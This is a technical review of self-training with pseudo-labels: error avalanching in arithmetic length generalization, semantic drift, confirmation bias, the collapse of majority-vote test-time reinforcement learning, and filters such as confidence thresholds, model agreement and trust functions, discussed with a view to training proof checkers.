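Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, had already taken a language model from 6-digit to 29-digit addition. In each round, their model worked out longer sums in steps and then learned to give the answers directly. To check its answers, the model simplified each sum five times, guessed the answer after each simplification, and took the majority guess. It also had to get the same result for *a* + *b* and *b* + *a*. Even with these checks, the process eventually broke down. The final model was at least 98% accurate up to 29 digits, but only 52% accurate at 32 digits and 0% from 35 digits on. Zhang and Parkes attributed this to "error avalanching", in which each model learns its predecessor's mistakes and adds its own.

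Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in reverse addition. A model's accuracy on the next length was usually lower than the accuracy of the labels it had just learned from. To find out how many wrong labels it takes to start an avalanche, they first examined the mistakes their models made. Wrong digits were mostly off by one, and missing digits were mostly missing from near the end of the answer. They then corrupted some of the pseudo-labels in one of four ways:

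- replacing the answer with a random number of the same length;
- changing the last three digits at random by one;
- deleting one, two or three of the last three digits;
- changing digits and then deleting some.

They did this at various rates, after round 5 in some runs and after round 20 in others, and then continued the process for five more rounds. The models tolerated wrong labels up to a certain rate, beyond which accuracy on the next level crashed. Random numbers did less harm than the more realistic errors. The models also tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after five.

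In another test, the models withstood having up to 80% of the labels for 19-digit sums replaced with random numbers. A model's own wrong answers did more harm than random ones, even when the labels were equally accurate overall. This is expected if the model's errors are partly systematic. The models still had correct labels for shorter sums, which helps explain why they withstood so many random labels.

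Models also memorised individual mistakes. When Lee and colleagues retested a model on 19-digit sums it had labelled wrongly, its accuracy on them fell further in later rounds. The errors didn't necessarily compound, since models could treat the wrong examples as exceptions and carry on to longer sums. Lee and colleagues conclude that the process can continue as long as incorrect examples don't dominate the training data.

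The effect of using more pseudo-labels depended on the quality of the first ones. Lee and colleagues trained ten models on sums of up to 10 digits, then trained each on between 10,000 and 1 million of its own answers to 11-digit sums. Models that started below 98% accuracy on the 11-digit sums got worse with more pseudo-labels, while the better models showed no clear trend. The total amount of training on 11-digit sums stayed the same, so a larger set contained a wider variety of wrong answers, each repeated less often. Models seem less able to learn varied errors as exceptions than a few repeated ones.

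### How large a step the model can take

In reverse addition and copying, Lee and colleagues also measured how far beyond its training lengths a model stayed over 99% accurate. This distance grew roughly in line with the number of rounds, so later rounds could add more lengths at once. If a model trained up to length *L* were always reliable up to 1.1 × *L*, using the whole reliable range each time would take it from 16 to 100 digits in about 20 rounds, instead of 84 at one digit per round. In multiplication, a faster schedule of this kind reached 10-by-10 products in 19 rounds instead of 41.

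But Lee and colleagues chose these larger steps by testing the model against correct answers at the harder levels. Developers without such answers don't know at which levels the model is still reliable, so they would need some other way to tell that a step is too large. Lee and colleagues leave this problem open.

There is some theoretical support for rapid progress. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that, for one artificial reasoning task, a transformer can double the length it can solve at each stage of self-training, up to a limit set by the task. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, consider a loop in which an external verifier lets only correct answers through. Apart from small corrections, their guarantee has the form

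next success rate ≥ 1 − *K*/√(*nx*)

where *x* is the current success rate, *n* is the number of questions per round, and *K* is a constant that is smaller when the model does about equally well on all questions. The product *nx* is roughly the number of answers that pass. If *K*/√*n* is 0.2, a model that starts at 10% has a guaranteed success rate of 37% after one round, 67% after two and 76% after three, and the guarantee levels off at about 77%. For a model that starts at 4%, the formula guarantees nothing.

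Even with a perfect verifier, progress can stall if the new problems are so hard that too few answers pass. Without a verifier, wrong answers end up in the training data too. Liu and colleagues find that training on easy problems before hard ones gives a better guarantee than training on a fixed mixture if the difficulty levels are moderately far apart, there are enough questions, and the starting model is good enough.

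### What the model brings with it

Pretraining, a language model's initial training on large amounts of general text, can allow larger steps. Lee and colleagues repeated the reverse-addition experiment with two of Meta's pretrained Llama models. The model with 3 billion parameters extended its range faster than the one with 1 billion, and both were faster than the small model trained from scratch.

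In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) took versions of one language model from different points in its pretraining and trained each on short sums or small mazes. Versions with more pretraining did better on larger problems, even though before this training the model could barely do reverse addition and the symbols used for the mazes were new to it.

Training on a related task can have a similar effect. Cai and colleagues trained models on sums of up to 16 digits together with two partial tasks of up to 32 digits: adding without carrying, and marking where the carries occur. Some of the models could then do complete sums of well over 16 digits. Training the models to copy the first of two long numbers didn't help, so exposure to longer inputs was not enough. Results varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random starting weights. For a proof checker,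 the related task might be checking formal proofs of research-level theorems, for which a proof assistant can supply correct labels.

A weaker start can stop the process almost at once. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, tried forward addition with models trained on sums of 3 to 7 digits, using Lee and colleagues' length filter and adding one digit per round. The models learned nine-digit sums in the first round and nothing longer in the next 15. Most of the labels they produced for sums of ten or more digits were wrong, and the filter didn't help because many wrong answers had the right length.

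### Building labels from solved parts

Shin and colleagues got much further by having the same models label long sums in pieces. To label 1133 + 2244, a model works out 11 + 22 and 33 + 44, and a program joins the results into 3377. This fails if there is a carry from one piece to the next, so they discarded such sums. The models reached 23 digits in eight rounds, with at least 97% accuracy at every length. In their main experiment, models trained this way could also solve sums with carries between pieces, perhaps because they had learned to carry within pieces.

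In another task, the models had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The method labelled long strings by joining two shorter ones and taking the longer of their two runs. This gives the wrong label if a run continues across the join, so Shin and colleagues filtered out strings where the symbols on either side of the join matched. The final accuracy was 97.6% on average, but close to zero when a run across the middle was three symbols longer than any run in either half. No training label contained such a long run. A filter can leave almost only correct labels and still remove the examples most useful for training the student.

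A proof checker could use the same idea by checking each lemma separately and accepting a proof if all its lemmas pass. But if the checker wrongly rejects 10% of sound lemmas, independently, a sound proof with ten lemmas has only a 35% chance of passing. A proof can also be invalid even though all its lemmas are true, if it applies one of them outside its conditions. This is like a carry between blocks, except that nobody has a simple rule for spotting it.

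### What arithmetic has and most judging lacks

Addition has an obvious scale of difficulty, and a program can produce any number of problems at every level. For most other tasks, people have to guess what will be hard for a model. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six test sets by how well thousands of language models had answered them. Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, mostly had little relation to this ranking. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on grade-school mathematics, but −0.08 on competition problems.

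Kordi and colleagues then divided each set into ten bands of difficulty and trained models on one band at a time. Training carried over best to neighbouring bands, and it sometimes made a model worse on distant ones than it was before training. Small steps in difficulty therefore matter, but a scale based on human judgement may put them in the wrong places. The ranking by Kordi and colleagues avoids this problem, but it requires knowing which answers were right, so it can't extend into a domain without labels.

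Agreement was also such good evidence for sums because a sum has one exact answer and countless wrong ones. When judges label proofs "correct" or "flawed", there is only one wrong label for each proof, so any judges who are wrong about it agree with each other. Suppose that five judges make independent errors and that a filter keeps a label if at least four of them agree. On proofs where each judge is right 80% of the time, 99% of the surviving labels are correct. On deceptive proofs where each judge is right only 31% of the time, like the models on 5-by-6 products, 6% of them are correct. Judges that share a blind spot would agree on wrong labels even more consistently.

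Many of the arithmetic errors could be spotted without knowing the correct answer, because something was missing. A wrong verdict of "correct" has no such visible sign. If a judge also writes out its reasons, a filter could discard reviews that skip part of a proof. It would still let through a complete review that accepts a false step, much as the length filter let through wrong sums of the right length.

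Finally, the rule for adding two digits and a carry is the same in the hundredth column as in the second, so a model that has learned the rule only has to apply it more times. Part of checking a proof is also the same at every level, since every step has to follow from earlier ones. But deciding whether a step follows requires knowledge of the concepts involved, and these change from school mathematics to research. If the teacher doesn't understand a concept, the student can't learn it from the teacher's pseudo-labels and has to get that knowledge from pretraining or from people who have it.

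## How confident errors reinforce themselves

A teacher that hasn't learned a concept may still label cases involving it with great confidence. Suppose a proof checker has learned that well-organised proofs are usually sound, and gives a tidy but flawed proof a 90% chance of being correct. The next checker then trains on the pseudo-label "correct". This raises the probability it gives to similar proofs being correct, perhaps to 95%, so it labels the next batch even more confidently. A filter that keeps only confident labels will let these errors through.

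Random errors don't build up like this. If a teacher mislabels 20% of proofs at random, four out of five labels are still right for every kind of proof, and a student that sees enough cases can learn the correct rule. But if the mislabelled 20% are all the proofs that use a certain theorem, more labels from the same teacher only make the student more confident in the mistake. This would explain why error avalanches in arithmetic started more easily from a model's own mistakes than from random numbers.

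### Semantic drift

Researchers ran into this problem when they built word lists from large collections of text. A program would start with a few examples of a category, such as female first names, and find phrases in which they often occurred. It used the phrases to find more names, the new names to find more phrases, and so on. Eventually it added "Iris" and "Rose". These also occur in phrases about flowers, which brought in other flowers, and the list of names gradually turned into a list of flowers, a process called semantic drift. Iris and Rose are first names, so drift can begin with correct labels if the program generalizes wrongly from them.

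One remedy, which Murphy and Curran (2007) explore in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*, is to build several lists that should not overlap, such as names and flowers, so that each list constrains the others. Later systems added further rules, such as requiring the "CEO of" relation to link a person to a company. All of these rules rely on knowledge from outside the loop. Somebody has to know which categories exclude each other, and a list of flowers doesn't stop the list of names from drifting into gemstones through "Ruby" and "Pearl".

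### Confirmation bias in neural networks

Neural network researchers usually call this problem confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines it as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels that the network itself predicted. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with correct labels for only 500 or 4,000 of them. During training, the network became much more confident in its predictions for the images it was getting wrong.

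Researchers have tried two remedies. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions, which discourages extreme confidence. The other guarantees a minimum number of trusted labels in each batch of 100 training images. With only 500 trusted labels, a batch would otherwise contain about one.

| Error rate on CIFAR-10 | 500 trusted labels | 4,000 trusted labels |
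|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 trusted labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

In a slightly different set-up, networks trained on the trusted labels alone had error rates of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. Plain pseudo-labelling therefore helped a lot with 4,000 labels but probably hurt with 500. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also reports that confirmation bias gets worse as trusted labels get scarcer. It adds that the accuracy of the earliest pseudo-labels matters a great deal, because much of the overfitting seems to happen then.

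Soft labels made gradual self-training fail on the rotated digits. Arazo and colleagues also used soft labels, but they added a term to the loss that pushes the student toward confident predictions, as hard labels do in gradual self-training.

In these experiments, the trusted images came from the same collection as the unlabelled ones, so they could provide evidence against the network's mistakes. A proof checker's trusted labels come from school mathematics, so repeating them in every batch would keep the checker accurate on school problems but would provide no evidence against errors it makes only on research proofs.

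### When the majority answer is the reward

Reinforcement learning makes the feedback easier to see. A model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those with high rewards. The reward normally comes from comparing each answer with the correct one. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the correct answer with the model's own majority vote. For each question, the model writes 64 answers, and the most common one becomes the pseudo-label. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions, without seeing their correct answers.

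He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this reward does to the model's answers to a single question. Training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the previous version of the model. If *p* is the share of answers that agree with the majority, a full round of training gives

new share = *p*e^(1/β) / (*p*e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

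The formula multiplies the majority answer's share by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the shares to add up to 1, whether or not the majority is right.

As a made-up example, suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, one popular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the remaining 30%. Suppose also that each round multiplies the most common answer's weight by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

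| Rounds | Popular wrong answer | Correct answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

The wrong answer started only ten percentage points ahead, and after five rounds it is 16 times as common as the correct one. If the correct answer had started at 40%, it would have reached 89% by the same calculation.

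The effect on average accuracy depends on how often the correct answer starts as the most common one. Suppose the most common answer to each question starts with a 40% share, and the correct answer starts with 30% whenever it isn't the most common. If the correct answer is the most common at the start on 60% of the questions, five rounds raise average accuracy from 36% to 56%. If that is true of only 20%, accuracy falls from 32% to 22%. In both cases, the average share of the most common answer rises from 40% to 89%, so the model's agreement with itself doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell.

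He, Zuo and colleagues prove that the model ends up always giving the initial majority answer if that answer stays in the lead and its share grows every round. Real training takes only a small step each round, so the process is slower. They also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence instead of agreement. On 22 of them, training did not change whether the model's most probable answer was correct. On two, that answer went from wrong to right, and on one it went from right to wrong.

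### When it helps

Majority rewards can still greatly improve accuracy across a whole test set. Zuo and colleagues used them to raise the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard American high-school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, an easier set. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

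Some of the models also became more accurate than their initial majority votes. On another set of competition problems, a smaller model's answers after training were, on average, more than 20 percentage points more accurate than its majority votes had been before. This couldn't have happened if the model had converged on its initial majority answer to every question. Training on one question must have changed its answers to others, so that some majorities switched from wrong to right.

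He, Zuo and colleagues found direct evidence that confident errors reinforce themselves. They picked 32 problems on which nearly all of a model's majority answers were wrong, then trained the model on them by rewarding answers that matched its own majority. The model became consistent in its wrong answers, but it improved on two other sets of problems. Learning to answer more consistently can help on questions where the model already leans towards the right answer, even if it was trained on questions where it leans towards a wrong one. Another explanation they cite for early gains is that the model learns to put its answers in the required format.

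Zuo and colleagues give another reason why wrong majorities may do little harm. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's answers were so scattered that most wrong answers also differed from the wrong majority, so they correctly received a reward of 0.

Training can reinforce a wrong answer even when most of the rewards are correct. Suppose the most popular wrong answer has a 10% share, the correct answer has 5%, and many other wrong answers split the remaining 85%. Then 85% of the rewards are correct, but the only answer that earns a positive reward is wrong. With the multiplier from the example above, the popular wrong answer's share would reach 58% after five rounds, and the correct answer's would fall to 2%. Scattered errors don't reverse this feedback, but they slow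 it down, which gives the model more time to benefit from other questions.

The method helps less on harder questions. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into its five levels of difficulty and trained a small model on each separately. The model gained 45 percentage points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that the share of majority answers that were wrong rose sharply with difficulty across three test sets. The procedure is meant to extend a model to harder cases, but its labels get worse as the cases get harder.

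### Collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues trained a small model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and compared majority rewards with rewards based on the correct answers. Majority rewards worked as well or better at first, but then accuracy fell while agreement kept rising. They tuned the training settings extensively, but even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

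The model remained stable for 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. He, Zuo and colleagues suggest that a model can fit a few dozen problems through small, local changes, while fitting many problems changes its behaviour in general. Training on a small test set may therefore be fairly safe, but it isn't much use for producing a judge for a whole new domain.

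Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, used majority rewards to train a general-purpose model with 1.5 billion parameters on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The majority answers were almost all wrong from the start. During training, the average share of the most common answer rose to nearly 100%, while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The same model had more accuracy to lose on 1,351 mathematics questions from a broader test, where majority rewards lowered it from 39.5% to 10.9%.

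Across five models and six test sets, majority rewards improved accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations, lowered it in four and led to collapse in three. A mathematics model and the largest general model improved on all six sets. Wang, Wang and colleagues reported results from the end of training rather than from the best intermediate version, because without correct answers nobody would know when to stop.

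### Why more votes don't help

A majority vote can be wrong because the model wrote too few answers, so that a less common answer came out ahead by chance. It can also be wrong because the model really does favour a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues separate the two mathematically for questions with two possible answers. If each of *m* independent answers is correct with probability ρ, then

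chance that the vote misses the model's favoured answer ≤ e^(−2*m*(ρ − ½)²)

Adding more answers makes the majority vote more likely to be right if ρ is above one half, and more likely to be wrong if ρ is below one half. At ρ = 0.4, the majority of 65 answers is wrong at least 73% of the time, and the majority of 257 is wrong at least 99% of the time.

Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore address only the errors due to chance. Their method makes smaller updates on questions where the vote is close, and it matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of the 30 combinations. Two of the runs on AIME 2025 still collapsed. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) likewise accepts a majority answer as correct only if the consensus is strong. This protects against noisy votes, but it still accepts wrong answers that have a strong consensus. Wang, Wang and colleagues say that such errors generally can't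 be identified without outside supervision.

Agreement may be useful evidence before training, as it was for multiplication, where separately trained models rarely made the same mistake. But once agreement is the reward, it rises whenever training works as designed, so the increase isn't evidence of accuracy. Asking a different model is a better test, although different models can share errors too.

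### Evidence from outside the loop

For some tasks, a program can supply the missing evidence. In Liao and colleagues' method, a second model turns each solution into a short program and runs it. If the result matches the solution's answer, that answer counts for several votes instead of one. On AIME 2024, this raised a small model's post-training accuracy from 15.8% to 20.8%. Discarding all unconfirmed answers worked less well, because the check was right only 73% of the time.

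Another experiment used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Ordinary majority rewards lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. When a logic solver checked the answers, accuracy rose to 78.5%.

Where no program can check the answers, as with proofs in ordinary prose, people may be able to label a few of them. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first confirmed that wrong pseudo-labels cause the collapse. The pseudo-labels became less accurate before the model's performance dropped, and training remained stable when the researchers used the correct answers to find and remove the wrong pseudo-labels. They then asked which questions are most worth paying to label when the budget covers only 20% of them.

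They measure a label's value by how much it would change training. For each question, the training method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread, which gives a list of positive and negative scores. The label's value is the distance between the list based on the correct answer and the list based on the majority answer, and it is zero if the majority is right.

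Computing this distance requires the correct answer, so their method, CARE, has to estimate the distance instead. One small classifier uses the distribution and length of the answers and the model's internal state to estimate whether each majority answer is right. CARE keeps the pseudo-labels rated most reliable. A second classifier estimates the distance for the remaining questions, and CARE obtains labels for those with the highest estimates and drops the others. Both classifiers keep learning from the labels CARE obtains.

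| Average accuracy on six mathematics tests | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% correct labels, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% correct labels, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All correct labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Correct labels for a random fifth of the questions made almost no difference, because the model still learned from the wrong majority answers to the other questions. The model did better when Wang, Lu and colleagues discarded the other pseudo-labels and trained it on that fifth alone. Much of CARE's advantage therefore probably comes from dropping pseudo-labels. CARE even outperformed a method that used the true distances to choose which questions to label but kept all the other pseudo-labels.

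### Two possible verdicts

A judge trained on its own majority verdicts would be more exposed to this feedback than a model that solves problems. When a problem solver's majority answer is wrong, any different wrong answers still correctly get no reward. A judge has only two possible verdicts, so a wrong majority makes every reward wrong. Suppose it reviews a flawed proof 64 times and 40 of the reviews call the proof correct. Training rewards those 40 and gives nothing to the 24 that found the flaw. If training scores each review against the group average, the scores are exactly the opposite of those the correct label would produce, and they push the judge away from the correct verdict.

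This also removes part of CARE's advantage. By its measure, all wrong majority verdicts are equally far from the truth unless the reviews are unanimous, and comparing unanimous reviews provides no information, so the second classifier would have nothing to rank. The first would still be useful because dropping or correcting wrong verdicts matters as much as before, but it needs cases with known ground truth to learn which majorities are likely to be wrong. On proofs that experts can't label, this classifier is itself a judge working outside its source domain.

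## Deciding which machine labels to keep

Every filter has to estimate which pseudo-labels are reliable, and CARE uses its first classifier to do this. A confidence threshold needs only the teacher's scores, while an agreement filter needs at least one more model. A trained filter like CARE's also needs cases with known ground truth to learn from.

### Confidence thresholds

The most common filter keeps a pseudo-label if the teacher's confidence is above a fixed threshold, often 0.9 or 0.95. If the teacher is well calibrated, at least 95% of the labels above a threshold of 0.95 are correct. Developers can check the calibration in the source domain and adjust the scores if necessary. One common adjustment, temperature scaling, divides the teacher's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled cases.

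A model's confidence may match its accuracy in the source domain but not in the target domain. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) calibrated a digit classifier on two collections of images and tested it on a third. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.5 percentage points on the first two collections and 16.2 on the third.

A change in how common each class is can cause this on its own. Suppose half of school proofs are sound, and 95% of those that a checker scores at 0.95 are sound. Only a fifth of research proofs are sound, but sound proofs get the same spread of scores as before, and so do flawed ones. The odds that a proof with a score of 0.95 is sound then fall from 19:1 to 19:4, a probability of 83%. Developers could correct for this if they knew the new share of sound proofs. But if flawed proofs also start to look more like sound ones, developers can't work out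 the correction without knowing which proofs are flawed.

A single correction to a model's confidence may not be enough. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), which covers object detection in images, notes that a shift between domains can make a model overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others. This can happen even after the model has learned to represent the two domains in similar ways.

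Most methods for calibrating a model without target labels rely on source data. Some give more weight to source cases that resemble target cases, but *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that they still calibrate on source cases, where the model is more accurate. Calibrating on pseudo-labels also makes the model look more accurate than it is, because each pseudo-label is the answer the model itself rates most likely. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies this problem in models that return a set of possible labels, which should contain the correct one with a chosen probability. Sets calibrated on pseudo-labels tend to contain it less often than that. The paper proposes replacing uncertain pseudo-labels with random ones, which makes the sets larger, but it uses source data to decide which ones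 are uncertain.

Earlier research summarised in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models and more pretraining data tend to improve both accuracy and calibration on shifted data.

### Accurate labels that add little

A higher confidence threshold usually makes the remaining labels more accurate, but it lowers coverage, the share of cases that keep their label. Those cases also tend to be the easy ones. Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026), in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, measured how useful such labels are. They trained a classifier to sort photographs of the sky into seven groups, such as clear sky, cumulus and mixed cloud. They then used it to label the rest of a collection of 10,000 photographs and kept the labels with a confidence of at least 0.95.

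Two copies of the classifier continued training for the same number of updates, one on the trusted labels and the pseudo-labels, and the other on only the trusted labels. The last column of the table gives the first copy's test accuracy minus the second's, to separate the effect of the pseudo-labels from that of extra training.

| Trusted labels | Coverage | Accuracy of kept labels | Accuracy of discarded labels | Effect of pseudo-labels |
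|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.5% | 94.6% | 66.4% | −0.3 points |
| 500 | 53.9% | 96.6% | 69.2% | −0.4 points |
| 2,001 | 63.1% | 97.3% | 72.1% | +0.1 points |
| 3,999 | 66.6% | 97.7% | 71.6% | −0.2 points |

The filter worked as intended, but the labels it kept were of no use. They over-represented clear sky, which the classifier already recognised almost perfectly, and under-represented mixed cloud, which it classified least accurately.

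With thousands of trusted labels, accuracy had little room to improve, since even 10,000 correct labels gave a test accuracy of only 73.5%. With 100 trusted labels, accuracy was 63.5% before the extra training, so there was more room to improve, but more than 3,000 mostly correct pseudo-labels still didn't help. Bou Dagher and colleagues trained only the last layers of a pretrained network, and a network that could also change its earlier layers might have learned more from the easy images.

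Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, point out that the discarded cases mostly lie near the boundaries between classes, where a classifier has the most to learn. Their method adds a small network that corrects the labels of discarded images, rather than simply keeping them, and estimates which images would be useful for training. The network learns by testing whether a trial update on the corrected labels improves the classifier on trusted and high-confidence cases.

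Adding it to five existing methods, in six settings each, reduced the error rate in all 30 combinations, by 1.5 percentage points on average. In one combination, the error rate fell from 38.1% to 34.9%, but only to 36.6% when the method chose the discarded images at random. Putting discarded images back with their original pseudo-labels was worse than leaving them out. The small network needs to learn from reliable cases in the same domain, and these are missing after a large shift.

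If the labels are meant for estimating a quantity rather than training a model, it may be better to use the scores directly than to turn them into labels. Suppose a perfectly calibrated checker gives half of all proofs a 90% chance of being sound and the other half 10%. A researcher labels the first half sound and the second half flawed, then compares their average lengths to estimate how much longer sound proofs are. Because 10% of the labels in each half are wrong, the difference appears to be only 80% of its true size. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (Kurbucz, 2026) derives a general formula for this bias and shows that using the probabilities directly avoids it. A stricter threshold may reduce the bias, but it leaves fewer cases, which makes the estimate noisier.

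The probabilities have to be right, though. If the true chances in the example were 95% and 5%, the corrected estimate would be 12.5% too large, which is the worst case Kurbucz's bound allows for errors of up to five percentage points.

### Malware that changes over time

The sky photographs all came from one collection, whereas *ADAPT* tests confidence thresholds on software that changes over the years. It trains a malware detector on labelled apps from one period, then retrains it every month on those apps and on newer ones the detector has labelled. Malware changes more than harmless software, so the detector becomes less confident about it. A single high threshold would discard much of the new malware, which is the data most important for retraining.

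*ADAPT* therefore has separate thresholds for malware and harmless apps and updates each of them every month:

new threshold = λ × average confidence for the class + (1 − λ) × base threshold

where λ is between 0 and 1. The researchers chose the base thresholds using labelled apps from the months after the training period. For Android apps described by the system functions they use, the best values were 0.96 to 0.98 for harmless apps and 0.63 to 0.70 for malware. The difference makes sense because malware authors try to make their programs look harmless, while nobody has a reason to make a harmless app look malicious.

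The main measure is the F1 score, which is high only if the detector catches most malware and most of its alarms are correct. On these apps, a neural network trained on data from 2012 averaged 57.0 between mid-2013 and the end of 2018. *ADAPT* raised this to 76.8, and retraining on correct labels raised it to 89.0. On another set of Android apps, from 2019 to 2021, a tree-based detector went from 44.9 to 57.1 with *ADAPT* and to 68.3 with correct labels. Pseudo-labels thus provided a bit more than half the gain from correct labels. The true gap between *ADAPT* and correct labels may be larger, because the retraining on correct labels left out some of *ADAPT*'s other training techniques.

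The low threshold for malware let through many harmless apps mislabelled as malware, and this got worse after about four years. On the apps from 2013 to 2018, the tree-based detector's false-alarm rate was 2.3% with *ADAPT* and 1.0% without retraining. The update rule may contribute to such errors because it lowers the threshold when average confidence falls. If confidence falls because the detector is making more mistakes, more wrong labels get through.

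A confidence threshold discards the apps the detector was least sure about, but correct labels for those apps made a much larger difference. With 50 such labels a month, the tree-based detector scored 81.3 on the newer Android apps without pseudo-labels and 81.7 with *ADAPT*.

### Agreement between models

Keeping only the labels that models agree on works well if the models make different mistakes, as they mostly did in multiplication. Suppose two checkers each judge 80% of proofs correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of proofs, and 94% of the shared verdicts are correct. If they both misjudge the same 15% of proofs, they agree on 90%, but only 83% of the shared verdicts are correct. The agreement rate is easy to measure without ground truth, but it is higher in the second case, even though the shared verdicts are less reliable.

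Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, tested whether agreement between models is a good way to choose training answers for multiple-choice questions. They trained eight students on equal numbers of a small teacher's answers, chosen either at random or from the questions on which two small models agreed. Two students started as copies of their teachers, and the other six were larger. Compared with random selection, selecting by agreement helped five students by up to 2 percentage points and hurt the other three by about 1 point.

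Agreement between models can also stop being informative if they keep learning from each other's labels. DroidEvolver, an earlier malware detector, used several simple models to label new apps and then retrained the models on those labels. According to *ADAPT*, a later study found that DroidEvolver's performance suddenly collapsed when the test data contained a realistic proportion of malware, because the models were reinforcing their own errors.

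### Trust functions

Uzunoğlu and colleagues' own filter uses the teacher's hidden state, the numbers a network computes internally while producing its output. These may contain information missing from the teacher's stated confidence about whether an answer is right.

1. The teacher answers questions from a source domain with known answers.
2. A small network, the trust function, learns to predict from the hidden state at the end of each answer whether the answer is correct.
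3. The teacher answers unlabelled questions from the target domain.
4. The trust function, without further training, scores these answers.
5. A student, usually a larger model, learns from the answers with the highest scores.

In a test on chess puzzles, the trust function had an AUROC of 0.96 when it used the hidden state at the end of the answer, but only 0.74 when it used the one at the end of the question, where it had only information such as how hard the puzzle was. It needed 50,000 labelled puzzles to reach 0.96. Its AUROC was 0.76 with 100 puzzles and 0.84 with 1,000.

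The main experiments gave the results below, where purity is the share of kept labels that are correct.

| Source domain | Target domain | AUROC | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a broad knowledge test | Five other multiple-choice tests | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Olympiad-level mathematics (OMNI-MATH) | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Grade-school word problems | Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.84 | 0.95 |
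| Chess puzzles | Other puzzles from the same collection | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The figures for multiple-choice questions are probably too high. The AUROC was at least 0.997 on three of the five tests (OpenBookQA and two versions of ARC), although the teacher answered fewer than half of the questions correctly on two of those three. The large training set distributed with MMLU includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, so the trust function may have been trained on some of the questions it later scored. This overlap could also explain why it did better on average when trained on MMLU than when trained on each test's own questions, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute to MMLU's size. The other two tests, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.76, are probably a better guide to how well trust functions transfer.

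### Students trained on trusted labels

Students trained on the filtered labels did about as well as students trained on the same number of correct labels. On the multiple-choice tests, the difference was not statistically significant for five of eight students. One did significantly better with filtered labels and two did worse. The largest student averaged 87.1% with filtered labels, 87.0% with correct labels and 79.4% before training. But it reached 86.0% with randomly chosen labels from a teacher that was right only 53% of the time, so most of its gain didn't come from the filter.

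Filtering mattered more when the trust function learned from grade-school problems and then filtered labels for competition problems. The student solved 45.8% of the test problems before training and 43.0% after training on randomly chosen labels. After training on filtered labels, it solved 51.1%, close to the 51.7% it reached with correct labels. This is good evidence that a filter can remain useful on somewhat harder cases than those it learned from.

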